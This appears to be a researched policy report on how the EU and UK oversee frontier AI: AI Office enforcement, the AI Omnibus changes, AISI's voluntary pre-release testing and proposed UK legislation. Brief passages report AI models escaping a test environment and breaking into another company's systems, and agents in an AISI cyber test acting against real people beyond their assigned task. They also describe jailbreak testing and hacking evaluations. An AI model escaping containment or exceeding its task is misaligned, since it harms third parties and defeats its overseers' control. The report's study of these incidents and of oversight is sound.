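The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other reports give the date on which the requests became known. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler concludes from the questions that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models qualify, written the documentation, appointed an EU representative where necessary, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

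The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must not be misleading. Article 91, which applies to models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information. A provider that ignored the August request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

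In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising reporting by the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

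As of early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal finding of infringement against any provider of a general-purpose model. After only four months, this is weak evidence of leniency. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year after that law's first duties for large platforms took effect. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. However, it had publicly opened that case by the fourth month, and it has not yet done the same against any AI developer.

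### Is the AI Office equal to the job?

Reports in 2026 put the AI Office's safety unit at between 36 and about 40 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the figure of 36 in July. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that the unit had 38 of the Office's 145 staff and that another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

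Even if all the new posts went to the safety unit, it would have about 76 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office but made it subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

How much this matters depends on what the Office tries to do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Several dozen people could probably read those companies' reports closely, and outside experts could help with the tests. It would be much harder for them to evaluate every new frontier model, especially when developers release several a year.

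Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thinks the problem goes beyond staffing. He told Politico that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders, also signed by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also objected that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example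 on training compute and test results.

The Commission says it is already enforcing the Act, mostly through dialogue. It said before August that it would continue the technical compliance dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. An official told Soares that the aim was a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has promised to keep enforcing the rules despite American resistance. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing and evaluation.

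Dialogue can work well, since a company may fix a weak safeguard faster if it is not defending itself in a formal case. But outsiders cannot tell whether companies are making such fixes, because the Commission does not publish what they say in the dialogues or what they change as a result. The critics' request for verification is therefore stronger than their complaint about the lack of fines. A published evaluation of even one frontier model would show whether the AI Office can test a company's claims, which a fine for late paperwork would not.

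Part of the difficulty is in the Act itself, and more staff would not resolve it. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over July's escape from a test environment, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed dozens of provisions and took effect just in time to stop the main high-risk rules from applying on 2 August.

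| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
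| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay for high-risk systems will have effects beyond the new deadline, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Under the original dates, a firm launching a CV-screening tool in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for many products, but it benefits companies that launch just before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

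Other changes also loosen the Act. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery moves largely out of the Act and into the EU's machine safety law. The Commission can also exempt some other products from individual high-risk requirements where existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

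The new ban tightens the Act and applies to more than specialised "nudification" apps. It covers any AI system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore be illegal to sell. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, more than double the maximum for breaching the general-purpose model rules.

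The AI Office also gained responsibilities and powers. It is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in online platforms and search engines designated as very large under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT falls into both groups because OpenAI makes its underlying model and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine.

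For these systems, the AI Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so its penalty could reach about €2.7 million a day.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no comparable right to enter a company's offices when it investigates the company as a model provider. But most frontier developers sell systems built on their own models, so the AI Office can inspect the same companies over those systems. It may use its findings only for the purposes of the AI Act, which apparently allows it to use them in a case about the model. The inspections would still miss much, because many of the leading developers keep most of their researchers and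 computers in the United States.

### What it left alone

The Omnibus does not amend Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 or 101, so the threshold of 10^25 operations, the duties of model providers, the Commission's powers over them and the maximum fine are the same as in 2024.

The one direct change is that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. It did so on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies can rely on a code that passes. Little changes for current signatories, but the EU has given up one way of giving the Code more legal force.

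In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's duties, including those on general-purpose models. The Commission ruled out any pause at the time. Four months later it proposed one for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models.

The EU has therefore only partly strengthened its rules. Frontier developers face more legal pressure than they did a year ago, mainly because powers written into the Act in 2024 took effect on schedule. The Commission's procedural rules made those powers easier to use, and the Omnibus added a ban and new inspections. But the EU has loosened the Act for companies that build or use high-risk systems, and people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for its protection.

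### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU has also dropped a proposal that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission put forward the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 because negligence claims over such harm are hard to prove. The person harmed usually has to show that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which can be almost impossible without access to the company's records.

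The directive would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. A breach of the AI Act could therefore have become useful evidence in a private lawsuit.

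In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who had led the European Parliament's work on the directive, still argues that the Commission has neglected AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly makes up for this loss. From 9 December 2026, national laws based on it must treat software, including AI, as a product, and claimants will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system would probably have a claim. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening tool would instead have to rely on discrimination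 or data protection law.

### American pressure

The withdrawal was announced on the day US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. American pressure on the EU's digital rules has since grown. In December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

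The Omnibus does not look much like a concession to Washington. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models, which weigh most heavily on American companies. The high-risk rules that it delayed also apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, many of which had lobbied for more time.

American pressure is more likely to affect how firmly the Commission uses its powers. According to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage. The fine against Google shows that threats do not always stop the Commission, but it has not yet had to decide whether to fine an American AI developer despite such threats.

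### The argument over simplification

The Commission presented the changes as simplification and justified them mainly by pointing to delays. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the standards were late, as were many of the national supervisory authorities. According to the Omnibus's recitals, these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs without good reason. On this view, enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have forced companies to guess what they meant, and small firms would have suffered most because they can least afford lawyers. The recitals also state that the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

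Opponents especially dispute that last claim. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the wider package of digital reforms, which also included changes to data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. Until the delayed rules apply, they do not protect people who face automated decisions about jobs, benefits or credit. Companies that prepared for the original date have also spent money that slower competitors saved.

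The Commission is partly responsible for the delay. The Act required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but they were still a draft in late July. This supports the Commission's argument that companies were not to blame for being unready, but it also means the Commission benefited from missing its deadline.

A delay was reasonable for companies that had no standards to follow, though the EU could have limited it better. The exemption for systems already on the market is harder to defend, because late standards do not justify why a tool sold in 2027 should still be exempt from the requirements once the standards are available. Parliament and the Council improved the Commission's proposal by setting fixed dates, rather than letting them depend on whether standards and other support were ready. Any further delay would therefore need another amending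 law.

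## How does the UK oversee frontier AI without a dedicated law?

The United Kingdom divides oversight of frontier AI between its existing regulators and the AI Security Institute (AISI). The regulators can demand information from AI developers and fine them, but only under laws on subjects such as personal data, online content and competition. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it needs the developers' consent and cannot block a release.

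### Five principles without a statute

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper states policy and has no legal force. This one asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
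- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge harmful decisions.

The government argued that regulators who already knew a sector would judge its AI risks better than a new body could, and that rigid early legislation might hold back innovation. For the CV-screening tool, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could examine whether it disadvantaged women or ethnic minorities, while the data protection regulator looked at how it used applicants' data. The white paper gave neither regulator new powers. The government expected to later create a legal duty for regulators to consider the principles, but it has never done so.

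The UK's sector-based approach works better for uses of AI than for general-purpose models, which belong to no particular sector. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms, but no single body coordinates the regulators. Four of the main regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the forum cannot tell its members what to do.

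### What the regulators can require of a developer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies to AI developers because they train models on huge amounts of text and images that include personal data. The ICO can demand information from a company, audit it, order it to stop using personal data in certain ways, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead about three months later, after making it easier for users to object. But if a company handles personal data lawfully, the ICO has no power over how capable or dangerous its model is.

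Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. This limit became a problem in January 2026, when people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images were spreading, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Data protection law does cover xAI's use of personal data, and the ICO, which enforces that law, opened its own investigation in February.

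Parliament has since started to close this gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make rules to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of criminals using AI services, including chatbots. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already published draft rules. The Act also makes it a crime to supply tools made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images or intimate images of real people. These offences seem to target purpose-built tools, which makes them narrower than the EU's new ban.

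The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules of conduct for companies with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market, and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their articles out of those summaries. The CMA can also review mergers, but in March 2025 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, after looking at it for more than a year.

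Suppose tests showed that Model A could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If its provider had complied with data protection law and did not dominate a market, none of these three regulators would have a clear legal basis to keep the model off the market.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Two bills in the government's 2026 programme affect AI. The more advanced is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports.

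The bill extends existing cybersecurity rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. It brings data centres and many companies that manage other organisations' IT under these rules (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). Regulators will be able to designate "critical suppliers", such as a company that provides diagnostics to the National Health Service. Ministers will be able to order specific precautions when a cyber threat endangers national security, and serious breaches will carry fines linked to turnover.

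Organisations covered by the bill must report a harmful incident to their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send both a fuller report within 72 hours. If hackers broke into a British data centre that hosts Model A, the data centre's operator would have to send these reports and then tell customers who had probably suffered harm, which may include Model A's provider. The duty extends to significant security incidents that have not yet disrupted a service, so the theft of a model's weights could count. But the operator would have the same duties if the servers held payroll records instead of an AI model, and it would not have to report that Model A had helped someone plan an attack.

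As introduced, the bill had no duties specific to frontier developers, but members of the Lords wanted to know whether it might still apply to them. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment in which Baroness Kidron asks whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" covers language models and chatbots. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

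On 19 October, the government tabled its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company, for example, could count as a critical supplier.

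Smith is right that this could be a significant new power and that Parliament had little time to examine it. But in Smith's example, a developer would come under the rules because an essential service relied on it, regardless of how capable its model was. The government plans to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act. The amendment may lead to duties for some frontier developers, but it has not created any yet.

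### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The Regulating for Growth Bill would mostly loosen rules. It would create "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products in real conditions while ministers or regulators temporarily relax particular laws. If a trial succeeds, the government could make the change permanent. The Prime Minister's Office gives AI medical devices as one possible use and is also considering AI sandboxes that cover several sectors.

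The bill would also give regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive a stronger duty to consider economic growth, and let ministers issue "strategic steers" on what that means. The government says this is not deregulation, because trials would have safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Its published plans for the bill contain no duties specific to frontier developers. A sandbox would help a hospital that wants to try an AI diagnostic tool, but would do little for a company such as OpenAI, which needs no permission to release a model in Britain.

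### From safety to security

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at that November's summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers also agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. No Act of Parliament defines what AISI does, so ministers can change its remit by announcement.

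In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so discrimination by AI mainly falls to regulators that lack AISI's access to unreleased models. In other respects, AISI's remit is wider than its new name suggests. It has since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and it also studies whether models could escape human control.

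The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In 2025, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but this is not a measure of AISI's budget because it also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). By October, two cyber defence pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, according to Narayan.

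### How a pre-release test works

AISI does not follow a fixed legal procedure, but a typical test has five stages.

1. AISI and the developer agree on what to test, how long it will take and what access the testers will get.
2. The developer gives AISI access to a near-final version of the model, usually on the developer's own servers. It may also provide a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do without its safeguards.
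3. Testers give the model questions and practical tasks, such as attacking a simulated computer network. They also look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals.
4. AISI compares the results with those of earlier models and, for some tasks, with human experts.
5. It reports to the developer and to security experts in government. It may also publish some of the results.

Developers can negotiate each part of AISI's access. They can withhold the weights, the training data, the unfiltered version of the model or the record of its reasoning, limit testing to a few days, or refuse access altogether. In April 2024, nearly six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given AISI access to their models before release. Cooperation then improved. In November 2025, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that AISI had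 tested more than 30 frontier models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

If a test goes badly, AISI can warn the developer and ministers, and suggest improvements. It cannot order the developer to make them, delay the release or impose a fine. Ministers have no specific power to stop a release either. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

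### Two evaluations from 2026

In April 2026, AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73% of separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

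The simulated network had no defenders, so the results do not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. In making its case for the cyber bill a month later, the government cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any earlier model AISI had assessed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer withholds a dangerous closed model from the public, Britain may have only about half a year to prepare before an open model with similar abilities is freely available. AISI can test open models without permission, but usually only after their release.

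### Have the findings changed any models?

AISI's findings have led developers to change the safeguards around their models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse while testing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given the testers access to unreleased safeguards and unfiltered versions of its models. In response to the reports, it made engineering fixes and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

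These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company said that AISI had delayed a release. Mythos is not a clear example of this either, because Anthropic had already limited it to selected organisations when AISI published its results.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contains some evidence that safeguards are improving. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI still found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its work is probably only one reason for the improvement, since companies also test their own safeguards.

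### The case for testing by agreement

AISI's main advantage is that it already has experts who test frontier models regularly. By the time the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, AISI had been testing these models for more than two years.

Agreements are also quicker to change than laws. When researchers discover a new risk, AISI can add a new type of test without waiting for Parliament. Developers also do not have to treat the testers as legal opponents. OpenAI's willingness to share unreleased safeguards suggests that this cooperation produces useful information, since a company under investigation might have disclosed only what the law required.

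In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several of them use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

Tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) can themselves go wrong. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The testers had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. It could resume most of the work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment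 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The case against relying on goodwill

Because testing is voluntary, the companies that most need it may be the least willing to allow it. A reckless developer can refuse AISI's tests and still sell its model in Britain, avoiding the time and money that a careful developer spends on cooperation. AISI's dependence on developers for access could also make it reluctant to publish harsh results, though there is no public evidence that it has withheld any for this reason. AISI has no legal powers so far, but several proposals would give it some.

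In September 2026, it became clear that developers' goodwill might not be enough to preserve AISI's early access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI lost its early access for 17 days, although the companies had not fallen out with it. Most of them are American and have more to fear from the US government than from the British one.

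British officials negotiated with the developers and the US government, including at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By 12 October, Narayan had told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access, for example by helping private British testing firms to grow and by researching ways to verify developers' claims. These measures would make AISI useful even if the US government intervened again, but they would not replace testing before release. A British law could require developers to provide access as a condition of selling their models in the UK. But if the US government forbade a company to comply, Britain might have to either waive the test or go without the model.

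## Why has the UK not passed an AI bill, and what is it seeking instead?

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. Ministers now argue that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree on common principles first. Two parliamentary committees have called for British law to impose duties on developers.

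### From a promise to a missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, was already vaguer. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for such developers, but did not name a bill.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said there would be a bill within a year. The bill would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI more independent of ministers. In a reply to a House of Commons committee in January 2025, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to publish its proposals for consultation shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology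 Committee report* (2025).

The consultation had still not appeared by October 2025, when a witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that ministers were rumoured to have postponed it again. The witness also objected to the bill's expected scope, which the government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law limited to future models would have done little about ChatGPT. Yet in June the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a more "comprehensive" bill that would also settle the dispute over AI and copyright. Ministers had apparently not decided whether to write a short bill for a few companies or a longer one that covered the whole industry.

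The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included the cyber security and growth bills but no AI bill. Burnham took office two months later and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

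### Why the bill stalled

The best-known explanation, reported by the Guardian in February 2025, is that ministers delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration and to avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two weeks before that report, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though Downing Street denied that it was following the US. Alignment with Trump cannot explain the whole delay, because ministers had originally hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, when President Biden was still in office.

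The US government's position now matters more to the UK debate over an AI bill. In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost its early access to new models at the White House's request. British officials worry that creating a new regulator could lead to AISI losing that access again, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026).

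Concern about growth also discouraged legislation, though it better explains why the government avoided a broad AI law than why it dropped the narrow one in the manifesto. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer who favoured regulation said that America feared falling behind China, while Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to the damage regulation had done in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the government had adopted an ambitious plan for AI growth in January 2025, the same month it promised legislation, and a law for a handful of mostly American developers would have cost most British firms little.

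The copyright dispute also delayed the bill. In December 2024, the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Musicians, authors and publishers fought the proposal, and the Lords repeatedly amended a separate data bill to force ministers to protect copyright owners. Once Kyle decided to put copyright and safety in the same bill, the safety rules had to wait for a settlement on copyright. Rules on testing models for dangerous capabilities did not depend on that settlement, so the delay was partly the government's choice.

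Narayan has argued that copyright law already prevents companies from training frontier models in Britain. The law lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. But a developer can train on licensed material, or train abroad and sell the finished model in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. It held that a model which does not store the images it learned from is not an "infringing copy". Getty later won permission to appeal against that ruling, but it had already dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law may keep training out of the country, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether a model sold there can help make a pathogen.

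The newest explanation for the lack of a bill is that Britain should wait for international rules. This does not explain the first two years, because in January 2025 the government promised legislation without any such condition. It is also hard to reconcile with Britain's failure to ratify an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which it signed in September 2024. Ministers could have ratified the convention without waiting for the G20, although this would not replace a bill because the convention would not require developers to have frontier models tested.

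A simpler cause throughout has been disagreement within government over what the rules should cover. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), published by openDemocracy in October 2026, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. These questions had been open since at least 2025, and the two committee reports answer them quite differently.

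### The human rights committee's bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. It focused mainly on current uses of AI. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places without consent.

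The committee wants an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a duty of due diligence on developers as well as deployers. If the CV-screening tool rejected applicants unfairly, the supermarket would no longer be the only obvious target, because the developer would also have to show that it had looked for such problems beforehand.

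In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said a single regulator would set policy, monitor how the rules were working and enforce them. Sobel added that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. But the proposals resemble the EU's rules for prohibited and high-risk systems more than its rules for general-purpose models. The bill would therefore be useful to a rejected job applicant, but it would not require the regulator to test frontier models for hacking ability.

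The government's reply was due by 14 November. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, complained that the government had not replied. They asked for a bill with duties throughout an AI system's life, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator and no exemptions that would weaken protection. They also asked the government to ratify the Council of Europe convention.

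Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the reply came on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. This does not answer the committee's complaint that nobody coordinates those regulators and that people have no remedy for harms that fall between the regulators' powers.

### Ten gaps in the law on frontier AI

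The business committee concentrated on the most capable models. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report appeared only five weeks later.

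The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) presents safety rules as a condition of growth. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year, leaving the economy as much as £400 billion larger after a decade. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely enough to achieve this unless they trust it. The committee includes members from the three largest parties in the Commons.

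The report identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Compared with current British law and the EU's rules, they are as follows.

1. Acceptable harm. British law does not define how dangerous a model may be before its developer must withhold it, so companies choose their own thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves this choice to companies.
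2. Access to models. A statutory power would end AISI's reliance on developers' consent. The European Commission already has a power of this kind.
3. Independent verification. A developer can publish a safety claim that no outsider has checked. AISI checks some claims, but certifying models is not its job.
4. Controls before release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The committee wants enforceable controls on training, internal use and containment (keeping a model inside the systems where its developer means it to run). Such rules could reach Google DeepMind's work in London more easily than training in California or China.
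5. Safety evidence before release. At present, AISI has to find a problem and persuade the company to act on it. If developers had to produce evidence of safety first, Model A's provider would have to show that its filters worked. The EU's Code already asks its signatories for such evidence.
6. Incident reporting. The cyber bill's reporting duties do not extend to harm that a model helps someone cause, whereas the EU's do.
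7. A power to stop. Ministers have no specific power to block a release, while the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model.
8. Irreversible release. Because nobody can recall published weights, safeguards must come before publication. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, and Britain has little control over a foreign company that offers them free online.
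9. Liability and redress. British product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software supplied online, so someone harmed by a model may have to prove negligence.
10. Whistleblowers. General employment law protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or threats to health and safety. An employee who reveals that a company skipped its own tests may not fit any of these categories, since without an AI law there may be no legal duty to breach.

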